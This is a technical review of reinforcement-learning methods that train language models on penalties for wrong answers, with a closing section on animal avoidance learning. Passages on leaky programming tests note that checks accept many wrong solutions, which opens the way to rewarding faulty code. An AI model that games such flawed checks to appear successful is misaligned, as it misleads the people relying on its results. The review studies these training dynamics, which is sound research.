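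They then varied the weights of right and wrong answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their size. Giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones produced the best results on new problems. More weight on right answers made the model improve faster on the practice problems but explore less. Too much weight on wrong answers slowed learning. They tested these weights only on this model, so the best ratio might well differ for others.

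In these tests, Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, with its ratio of 0.1, beat DAPO on each of the three models by 0.8 to 1.2 points, averaged over five sets of questions. Tang and colleagues' own method scored another 2.5 to 3.4 points higher. It gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong answers. These tokens have double weight at the start of training, and the extra weight disappears by step 200. Penalties for confident mistakes seem to be most useful early on, while the model still needs to explore.

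All three models derive from Qwen, including the one from DeepSeek. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. They first used Pass@k to measure how well each model could already do each task. Negative-only training worked mainly on tasks that a model was already good at, and failed on unfamiliar tasks where standard training could still succeed. In one set of puzzles, for example, standard training raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%. Negative-only training generally helped keep entropy stable, but this did not always make the answers more accurate.

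Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B can improve at mathematics even when its rewards contain no information about the answers. Training with random rewards raised its score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 40.8% to 57.5%. Rewarding wrong answers raised it to 57.0%, and rewarding right ones raised it to 71.0%. Llama's score fell from 32.5% to about 27%, whether the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Any result from Qwen on mathematics therefore calls for caution, and some of its improvement after negative-only training may have little to do with the penalties.

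One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of a test problem, it completed the text word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But random rewards also helped both models on a type of puzzle that neither seemed to have been trained on, but that both could already solve fairly well. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's existing ability matters more than whether it has memorised the test.

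### Near misses

Wrong answers also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions and a method without penalties. They trained one copy of a model to imitate right answers and another to imitate wrong ones. To choose an answer, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second.

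One question is what a flower can become. Suppose the first copy gives log-probabilities of −1.0 to "a fruit" and −0.9 to "a leaf", so on its own it would choose the leaf. If the second copy gives −1.5 and −0.8, subtracting its values from the first copy's leaves +0.5 for the fruit and −0.1 for the leaf, and the combined model chooses the fruit. The second copy helps because it is good at identifying plausible wrong answers.

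The table shows accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are not Qwen models.

| Model and test | Original | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
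| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came suddenly. For Mistral on ARC, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers raised it by less than one point on average. Training on right answers was almost unnecessary, since the results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret used the original model as the first copy.

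They then compared three sources of wrong answers for ARC: the other options for the same question, wrong answers to different ARC questions, and text from an unrelated test. The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. Training on right answers had made the first copy only slightly less likely to give plausible wrong ones, and the second copy made up for this weakness.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have known the right answers but given too much probability to plausible alternatives. This agrees with the explanation for Qwen's results. But accuracy reached 70% even when the wrong answers were unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a question about chemical compounds, so part of the gain must come from something other than learning to recognise particular mistakes.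 A language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, so the second copy may also have learned to recognise machine-written text. The method compares given options, so it can't easily be used to write answers.

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for near misses in longer mathematical reasoning. They trained a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The model received the highest reward when its format was correct, its final answer was wrong and two other models rated its reasoning highly. In one example, a wrong solution got a slightly higher rating than the correct one, 3.34 against 3.21. The trained model's wrong solutions relied more on false facts and misremembered theorems, while ordinary wrong answers more often contained obvious errors of logic.

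They then used these solutions in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer came from the model's own correct solutions. All the models in the table had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over seven tests.

| Model | Before | With ordinary wrong answers | With plausible wrong answers |
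|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible wrong answers worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but it raised scores by only 0.24 to 0.55 points over the earlier training. The paper's summary claims an average gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. That figure matches the gap between 39.89 and 37.86, where 37.86 is the score of a Qwen model that had also learned to imitate wrong solutions. The gains were also uneven. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, but fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on a test of advanced science questions.

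These experiments also don't show that a model can learn from near misses alone, because every pair included a right answer. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the "worse" answer be wrong, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3% to 27.0%.

A near miss may share all but one of its steps with a correct solution, so a method that penalises whole answers makes those shared steps less likely too. *ResRL* (2026) tries to avoid this by comparing the model's internal representations of right and wrong answers and suppressing only the part of a wrong answer that doesn't overlap with the right ones.

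### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these, without experiments of its own. It argues that AI developers should concentrate on teaching models what people reject, because prohibitions have a simpler structure than preferences.

Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, and qualities such as detail and brevity affect each other. Cheng argues that no set of comparisons can capture all of this, so a model learns a shortcut, such as agreeing with the user. A prohibition, such as one against inventing references, is easier to check because an answer either breaks it or doesn't. Each new prohibition also rules out more answers without readmitting any already excluded. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable. The argument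 draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

Cheng cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence, but their experiment didn't compare prohibitions with preferences. Both halves of the training used the same list of correct answers, and with unlimited samples they would have had the same effect. Cheng's other main example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises answers according to written principles. Many of those principles are prohibitions, but the method also trains the model on comparisons between pairs of answers, which Cheng considers an inferior kind of feedback.

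The claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable answers is also doubtful. Ruling out mistakes helps only if the model is likely to replace them with something good, and Qwen3-8B-Base replaced them with garbled text. A blank reply breaks no rule against inventing references or writing harmful software, but it is useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. But even some safety rules depend on context, since instructions for opening a lock may be harmless when given to a locked-out tenant but harmful when given to a burglar.

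Cheng also predicts that more capable models will have learned more about what to leave out, and so will write shorter, denser answers. Tang and colleagues found that negative-only training made answers longer and positive-only training made them shorter. This counts against the idea that learning what to avoid makes a model more concise, though it doesn't test Cheng's prediction directly, because that prediction compares models of different ability.

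Popper's point applies best when a check can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. One failed test shows that a computer program has a fault, but the program may pass every available test and still fail another. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with answers from Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong |
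|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic rules | 100% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for its own errors | 95.8% | 46.3% |

The first four checks never reject a right answer, because every right answer has to pass them. But on TACO, nearly two-thirds of the answers that passed were wrong, so rewarding every pass would mostly reinforce faulty programs. Penalties based on these checks are therefore more reliable than rewards.

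Xu and colleagues therefore penalise rejected answers and don't directly reward accepted ones. The penalty shrinks once an answer has become less likely than it was under the original model, which limits how far training can lower its probability. They also multiply the penalty by the share of answers to the same problem that passed the check. If two of eight answers pass, the penalties for the other six have a quarter of their normal weight. If none pass, the penalties are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, since penalising every answer would give no indication of which other answers to prefer.

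This method had the highest average Pass@16 on the five tasks. For Qwen3-4B, it scored 52.9%, compared with 46.9% for the original model, 48.9% for GRPO and 50.7% for the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 52.1%, 44.9%, 48.3% and 48.8%. Pass@16 favours methods that keep answers varied, so the advantage might be smaller when the model gives only one answer. The method also requires a count of the answers that passed, so it doesn't learn entirely from wrong answers.

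Rewarding some wrong answers by mistake doesn't always ruin training, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper compares a model trained with such faulty tests with one trained with stricter tests. Both models improved, and the model trained with faulty tests didn't increasingly produce the wrong solutions that its tests rewarded. A task that accepts one wrong solution may still reject most others, so its rewards can be much more reliable than those on TACO.

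## Why does training on wrong answers become unstable?

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base ended up writing garbled text when it learned only from its wrong answers, and Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of such training. Researchers have found several causes. A penalty can keep acting on an answer the model has already stopped giving. Penalties can also make right answers less likely if they share steps with wrong ones. Over a long training run, heavy penalties can confine changes in the model's weights to almost a single direction.

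### A penalty has no floor

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the logarithm of an answer's probability when the answer is rewarded and lowers it when the answer is penalized. Rewards can raise this logarithm only to 0, the point at which the model always gives the right answer, but penalties can lower it without limit. Each tenfold drop in a wrong answer's probability, such as from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001, lowers the logarithm by another 2.3.

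Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this matters when a model trains on old answers. Suppose an earlier version of the model wrote each stored answer y with probability μ(y), and the current model gives it probability π(y). With rewards of +1 and −1, training maximises

(sum of μ(y) log π(y) over right answers) − (sum of μ(y) log π(y) over wrong answers)

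The first sum is at most 0, but the model can make the whole expression arbitrarily large by pushing the probability of a single stored wrong answer towards zero.

Fresh answers avoid this problem because a model rarely generates an answer to which it gives a low probability. Suppose a one-token wrong answer makes up 20% of the stored data, but the current model gives it a probability of 0.1%. It would appear about once in 1,000 new answers and so receive few penalties, but it is still one in five of the stored answers. Each penalty lowers its score by an amount proportional to 1 − π, which is now 0.999, so the penalties have nearly their full strength. (The formula in the previous section had an extra factor of π because it followed the probability itself, not its logarithm.) The answer's probability can barely fall further, but the network uses the same parameters for everything it writes,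 so the continued changes eventually ruin its other answers too.

Developers still have good reasons to use old answers. Testing a program or collecting a person's rating can take minutes or hours, and training only on fresh answers means waiting for each result and then discarding the answer after one update.

The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by π/μ. In the example this is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the old penalty counts about as much as it would among fresh answers. But for a long answer, the ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145, and one answer can dominate the update. The correction also slows learning from right answers that have a low probability under the model.

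Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, therefore gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of π/μ, capped at 1. The penalty for a wrong answer fades as the model stops giving it. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the training objective then has an upper limit. If old wrong answers kept any minimum weight above zero, the objective would have no upper limit.

The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 problems, then trained on them once without writing new ones. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output was unusable. PPO made little progress, because it stops learning from most answers once their probabilities have changed by about 20%. With TOPR, the model kept improving and clearly beat one trained on right answers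 alone. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR almost doubled the original model's Pass@1.

Ordinary importance sampling did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limit the size of each update. Le Roux and colleagues then loosened that limit and used data in which 60% of the answers were wrong. After training with importance sampling, 31% of the model's solutions were bad, up from 12% before training, while TOPR still improved the model.

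### How much weight should right answers get?

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between right and wrong answers by subtracting a baseline c from every reward. A right answer then has a weight of 1 − c and a wrong one 1 + c. If a fraction p of the answers are right, their share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.6, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 20%. Results were best when right answers had about 10–20% of the weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data. Performance dropped noticeably once their share passed 50%.

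Choosing the data to reach such a share worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. In another experiment with several rounds of training, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. This brought Pass@1 on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they chose answers at random. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

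Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the opposite for old data. They argue that a model has little to learn from mistakes it would no longer make, so it should concentrate on successes. Their method, AsymRE, uses an advantage of r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the model learns only from right answers when V = 0 and only from wrong ones when V = 1.

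They worked out where this training ends when every answer has its own independent score. If V is below the average reward of the old policy, V_μ, the final probability of answer y is

[μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ]⁺ / (V_μ − V)

The ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old policy gave right answer A 50% of the time, right answer B 20% and a wrong answer 30%, so V_μ = 0.7.

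| Baseline V | Right answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A higher baseline makes the model drop more answers, including right ones. Once V reaches V_μ, usually only one answer remains, and above that point the final policy can be worse than the old one. Dropping B does no harm here, but if rewards could take more than two values, the dropped answer might be the best one. With a very low baseline, though, the model improves slowly from one round to the next.

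The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because AsymRE and TOPR limit old penalties in different ways. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ log π(y) to the objective for every stored answer y, right or wrong, which rewards the model for imitating the older version that produced it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret AsymRE this way. This imitation keeps old penalties from pushing the model too far, but it also limits how much the model can improve before it needs new answers. TOPR makes old penalties fade instead, so it can safely give wrong answers more weight.

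A separate test of AsymRE on old data had mixed results. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on a set of 500 MATH problems and 5.4 points higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 points lower on the AMC 2023 competition and 4.3 points lower on the AIME 2025 competition.

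Old data can also unbalance the positive and negative parts of the loss. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group of answers, but the two parts of the loss may not cancel because, as *ASymPO* (2026) points out, each advantage multiplies a log-probability under the current model. Suppose four right answers have advantages of +0.5 and four wrong ones −0.5, and the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for all eight. Each side then contributes 1, so they cancel. If the model changes so that the average for the wrong answers is −1, their side contributes 2, although the advantages are the same.

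### Right answers that share steps with wrong ones

Penalties can make correct steps less likely even when the answers are freshly sampled. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, all starting with the same correct step, and only two reach the right answer. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The shared step receives 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 from the right solutions and 6 × (−0.25) = −1.5 from the wrong ones, so it becomes no more likely. If one of the right solutions had started differently, the total would be 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, and training would make the step less likely.

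Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training leaves a right answer y⁺ with

log π_after(y⁺) < log π_before(y⁺) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. The right answer has either become less likely or hardly gained. The steps don't have to match word for word. It is enough that the model represents them similarly, because a change to one then also affects the other.

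Deng and colleagues measured this effect in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. Many right answers became barely more likely, and with DeepSeek-1.5B a significant share became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties for wrong answers from the update, the gains were several times larger on many of these problems. The gains were smallest where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

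In a full training run with Qwen-Math-1.5B, removing the penalties altogether (positive-only training) led to an average score 1.3% lower than GRPO's. Deng and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of right answers. They report consistent improvements over GRPO in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

### Collapse in search agents

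The effect is much more severe in models that use a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the returned documents, and either searches again or answers. Training these models with GRPO often collapses, and *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the collapse to lazy likelihood displacement.

In one run, the probability of right answers stayed almost level at first while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability fell slowly but the reward kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would not have noticed a problem. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and the reward collapsed.

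By step 140 of these runs, about 60% of wrong answers started with a search that found the same documents as a right answer, and the penalty made this good search less likely too. The retrieved documents also differ from the model's own writing, which makes the model less sure of what to write next. A penalty changes the score of an unlikely token more than that of a likely one, as the factor 1 − π implies. Each drop in confidence therefore makes the next penalties stronger, a cycle that Deng and colleagues call a "death spiral". Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of right answers on more than half of the questions they tested.

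Their remedy, LLDS, protects answers that scored at least the group average. It adds a penalty only if an update makes a whole search or reply less likely, and the penalty counts only the tokens whose probabilities fell. For example, if the log-probabilities of three tokens change by +0.2, −0.5 and −0.1, the total falls by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. LLDS multiplies this penalty by a constant and adds it to the loss. Without the penalty, a model with 3 billion parameters collapsed around step 200. A constant of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and 0.2 prevented it.

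The table shows the average percentage of questions answered exactly right over seven sets. "Instruct" models, unlike "Base" ones, have learned to follow instructions.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

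The GRPO scores come from an earlier study and are the best before collapse, so comparing against them doesn't exaggerate the benefit of LLDS. PPO is more stable than GRPO in this setting, and the gain over PPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Base is only 4.9 points. For Qwen2.5-3B-Base, standard LLDS reached 36.0%. The 44.0% comes from a version that protects final answers less, to encourage more searching. Deng and colleagues report this as a 45.2% relative improvement over GRPO, but the improvement calculated from their scores is 41%.

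### Penalising only what is different

*ResRL*, introduced in the previous section, is designed to penalize steps less when wrong answers share them with right ones. It uses the model's internal representation of each token, which is a long list of numbers. For each problem, the program finds the few directions in which the tokens of right answers mainly vary, then measures how much of each wrong-answer token lies outside those directions. Suppose each token had only two numbers, and right answers varied only in the first. A wrong-answer token at (5, 0) would have nothing outside that direction and would get the smallest penalty. One at (3, 4) would have 4 outside it and would get a larger penalty.

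The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem in six mathematics tests. "Weighted" is Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives right answers a tenth of their normal weight.

| Model | Original | GRPO | Weighted | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The paper's headline improvement of 9.4% over the weighted method is the relative gain for Qwen3-4B. The other two models gained 2.3% and 4.5%. In programming, Qwen3-4B solved 43.2% of LiveCodeBench problems per attempt when trained with ResRL, compared with 39.5% with GRPO and 32.8% with the weighted method. ResRL also adjusts the reward to discourage long answers, so sparing shared steps may not account for the whole gain.

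### Too much weight on either side

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied much longer training runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Both models had already learned to reason step by step from examples.

They split each update into two parts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and right and wrong answers have weights w_S and w_F, the positive and negative gradient masses are

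m_S = w_S × p

m_F = w_F × (1 − p)

The update is m_S times the average direction that makes right answers more likely, minus m_F times the corresponding direction for wrong answers. With the average reward as the baseline, the masses m_S and m_F both equal p(1 − p), as in the question-answering example in the second section. Decugis and colleagues divided m_F by δ, so δ = 0.5 doubles it. With unlimited fresh samples, this division would change only the size of the update, as the previous section explained, but real training uses a limited number of samples.

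Extra weight on right answers drained the model's entropy, as positive-only training did for Zhu and colleagues. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of right solutions to a problem. The paper gives this approximation for the change in entropy H after a step with learning rate η:

ΔH ≈ η[(m_S − m_F)H − Cov(A, log π)]

The last term is the covariance between advantages and log-probabilities. When better answers are also more likely, this term is positive and lowers entropy even if the masses are equal. The first term appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, extra weight on right answers would raise entropy, but in Decugis and colleagues' explanation and measurements, it lowers entropy.

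Extra weight on wrong answers kept entropy high and made the model learn quickly at first. Later the reward fell, the model solved fewer problems within 100 attempts, and ordinary GRPO caught up. To find out why, the paper compared the model's parameters before and after reinforcement learning, focusing on the output layer, which turns internal representations into token scores. A single direction accounted for 78–96% of the change in this layer, compared with 61–62% when right and wrong answers had equal total weight. The layer also accounted for about 90% of the change in the whole model, compared with less than 10% under equal weighting.

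Wrong programs fail in many unrelated ways, so the updates from individual programs largely cancel when training adds them together. The remaining update teaches the model something general, roughly to stop writing tokens that aren't code. This helps early on, but repeating it can't teach the model how to solve a new problem. From about step 600, successive updates pointed in almost the same direction.

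Their schedule, FADE, adjusts the balance during training:

δ = 1 + (current entropy) − (target entropy), kept between 0.3 and 1

The target is half of the initial entropy. The two masses stay equal until entropy falls below the target. If it falls 0.4 below, δ is 0.6 and wrong answers get 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times their normal weight. FADE also multiplies every advantage on a problem by (1 − p)^(α − 1), where

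α = 3(1 − p̂)/(2p̂), kept between 1 and 3

and p̂ is the recent average success rate. When p̂ is 0.3, α is 3, and a problem that the model solves 25% of the time has nine times the weight of one it solves 75% of the time. When p̂ reaches 0.6, α is 1 and the two have equal weight.

FADE reached its best Pass@1 earlier than the best fixed weighting did, by 20,000 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 2,000 steps with the larger one. Entropy collapsed without the changing δ, and answers became less varied without the changing α. The target also needs to be chosen carefully, because a high one triggers the extra penalties sooner. With a target of 1.3, a single direction again accounted for 91% of the change in the output layer.

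### Giving hard problems more weight

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the weight of hard problems separately. GRPO gives about half as much weight to a problem the model solves once in 16 attempts as to one it solves half the time. One of their alternatives divides the advantage by the success rate, which gives the harder problem almost twice the weight of the easier one. When every answer to a problem is wrong, this alternative still gives each answer an advantage of −1, whereas under GRPO the model learns nothing from that problem.

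The benefit of the new weightings depended on how good the model already was. Qwen2.5-3B started at 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles and reached about 80% with two of them, compared with 74% for GRPO. A Llama model that started below 2% on GSM8K also did better with extra weight on hard problems. But two models that had already trained on worked examples and started at 30–40% did equally well with either weighting. All the answers were newly generated, so these results don't show whether it would be safe to repeatedly penalise every answer to a hard problem using old data.

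### Where the results agree and conflict

| Work | Models | Tasks | Answers | Recommended balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 8B | School mathematics | Old | 10–20% of the weight on right answers, with fading penalties |
| Arnal and colleagues | Llama 8B and Qwen 3B | Reasoning | Old | More weight on right answers |
| Decugis and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B and a 32B model | Programming | Regularly renewed | Equal at first, then more weight on wrong answers |

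Le Roux and colleagues, Decugis and colleagues and the two studies led by Deng all found that training on wrong answers is useful if something limits the damage, such as a fading penalty, protection for shared steps or a balance that changes during training.

Zhu and colleagues' weighted method is close to the balance that Le Roux and colleagues recommend. Their Qwen model initially solved 63% of the MATH test problems. If it did equally well on the training problems, right answers, each given a tenth of the normal weight, made up 0.063/(0.063 + 0.37) ≈ 15% of the total weight. This share would have grown as the model improved.

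Decugis and colleagues' advice to start with equal masses is harder to reconcile with a share of 10–20%. The length of training may explain part of the difference. Decugis and colleagues found that extra weight on wrong answers sped up early learning and did harm only later. Le Roux and colleagues compared balances after a single pass through stored answers, which may have been too short for the harm to appear. How much wrong answers have in common could also differ between school mathematics and competitive programming.

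Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering the baseline on old data, so the poor long-run results of raising it don't count against their advice. The results and the advice appear to conflict because Decugis and colleagues mistakenly list the method among those that put extra weight on wrong answers, on the grounds that it adds a constant to the baseline.

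## How do animals learn to avoid punishment?

A rat hears a tone, and a few seconds later it gets a shock through the floor unless it presses a lever. A well-trained rat presses on almost every trial, so it almost never gets a shock. Something must have strengthened the pressing, even though the rat gets no food or anything else for it.

Early psychologists rejected the obvious explanation that the rat presses because pressing prevents the shock. According to *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), they refused on principle to explain an action by an event that had not happened. Some of them treated avoidance as a reflex instead. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs learned to flex a leg at a signal that came before a shock, much as Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. But avoidance differs from Pavlov's experiment because the animal's own action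 prevents the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got the food whether or not they salivated.

### Two-factor theory

In 1947 the American psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed that avoidance involves two kinds of learning. First, the animal learns that the tone predicts a shock, so it comes to fear the tone. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which one event becomes a signal for another. Second, the animal finds an action that stops the tone or moves the animal further from it, and the drop in fear strengthens that action. On this theory, the animal acts to escape the tone, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

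In 1953, Richard Solomon and colleagues tested whether fear drives avoidance, using dogs that had learned to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock. They switched off the shock for good and sounded the buzzer many more times, a procedure that usually makes fear fade. If fear drove the jumping, the dogs should have stopped as they became less afraid, but Krypotos and colleagues report that they went on jumping long after the shocks had ended.

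Exposure therapy for anxiety disorders provides similar evidence. Patients repeatedly face a feared object or situation until their fear declines. Two-factor theory implies that if patients leave a session while still afraid, their relief will strengthen the habit of leaving. Therapists therefore often kept patients in the session until they were calmer. But in the studies that Krypotos and colleagues cite, patients who stopped while their fear was high improved about as much as those who stopped when it was low.

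Animals also learn to avoid shocks that have no warning signal. Murray Sidman gave rats shocks at fixed intervals, and the rats learned the response that prevented the shocks. Defenders of two-factor theory replied that the passage of time can serve as a signal, since a rat that hasn't pressed for a while has reason to expect a shock. Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline made this reply harder to defend in 1966, when they gave rats shocks at unpredictable times. The rats learned to press a lever even though pressing it only made the shocks less frequent and didn't stop them.

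Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, gives the usual defence against both objections. Cues from the passage of time can become frightening even if the experimenter never presents a signal, and "fear" should mean an internal state or expectation, which need not show in trembling or a racing heart. Baron and Perone (2001), in *Explaining avoidance*, likewise argue that the theory is still viable because it directs researchers to look for the cues that connect an action with its remote or improbable effects. This defence makes the theory harder to refute, because an experimenter can nearly always suggest some unseen cue. Even so, *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) notes that the theory's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

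### Reaching safety as a reward

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of avoidance that doesn't require the animal to feel less afraid each time. *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) applies the prediction error from the first section to this problem. Such accounts generally use an actor-critic model. The critic estimates the value of each state, while the actor keeps a score for each action and chooses higher-scoring actions more often. The same prediction error adjusts both the critic's estimates and the actor's scores.

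The critic corresponds to Mowrer's first factor, since it learns that the tone is bad, and the actor corresponds to the second. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) points out that these models also incorporate the rival theory that animals choose actions by the long-term results they expect.

*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* describes a simulated rat of this kind. A shock gives it a reward of −4 or −8, pressing the lever costs 0.2, and its discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the rat has first heard the tone without a lever in reach, and its critic has learned that the tone is worth −4. A lever then appears. The rat happens to press it, gets no shock and reaches a safe state worth 0. The prediction error is

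−0.2 + 0.9 × 0 − (−4) = +3.8

The rat received only a small penalty, but it had expected a much larger one, so the actor raises the score for pressing. With a learning rate of 0.1 in both parts, the value of the tone rises to −3.62 and the score for pressing rises by 0.38.

The next table continues the example, assuming the rat presses on every trial. The last column gives the chance that it would press next time. This assumes that the alternative is to stay still and that the actor turns the difference between the two scores into a probability in the standard way.

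| Trials with a press | Value of the tone | Score for pressing | Chance of pressing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | −1.52 | 2.48 | 92% |
| 20 | −0.66 | 3.34 | 97% |
| 50 | −0.22 | 3.78 | 98% |

After 50 trials, the tone is hardly worse for the simulated rat than the effort of pressing, so the rat has almost nothing left to fear. It keeps pressing because the actor's score for pressing falls only after a negative prediction error, and the errors have shrunk towards zero. Solomon's dogs also kept avoiding the shock while showing little fear. The simulation's numbers would be the same if the experimenter had disconnected the shock before the first press.

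The model can handle Herrnstein and Hineline's result too. Suppose a simulated rat has a 30% chance of a shock of −4 at every step, and pressing the lever lowers the chance to 10%. If each condition lasted for ever, the first would be worth −1.2/(1 − 0.9) = −12 and the second −0.4/(1 − 0.9) = −4. A press that brings no shock then has a prediction error of

−0.2 + 0.9 × (−4) − (−12) = +8.2

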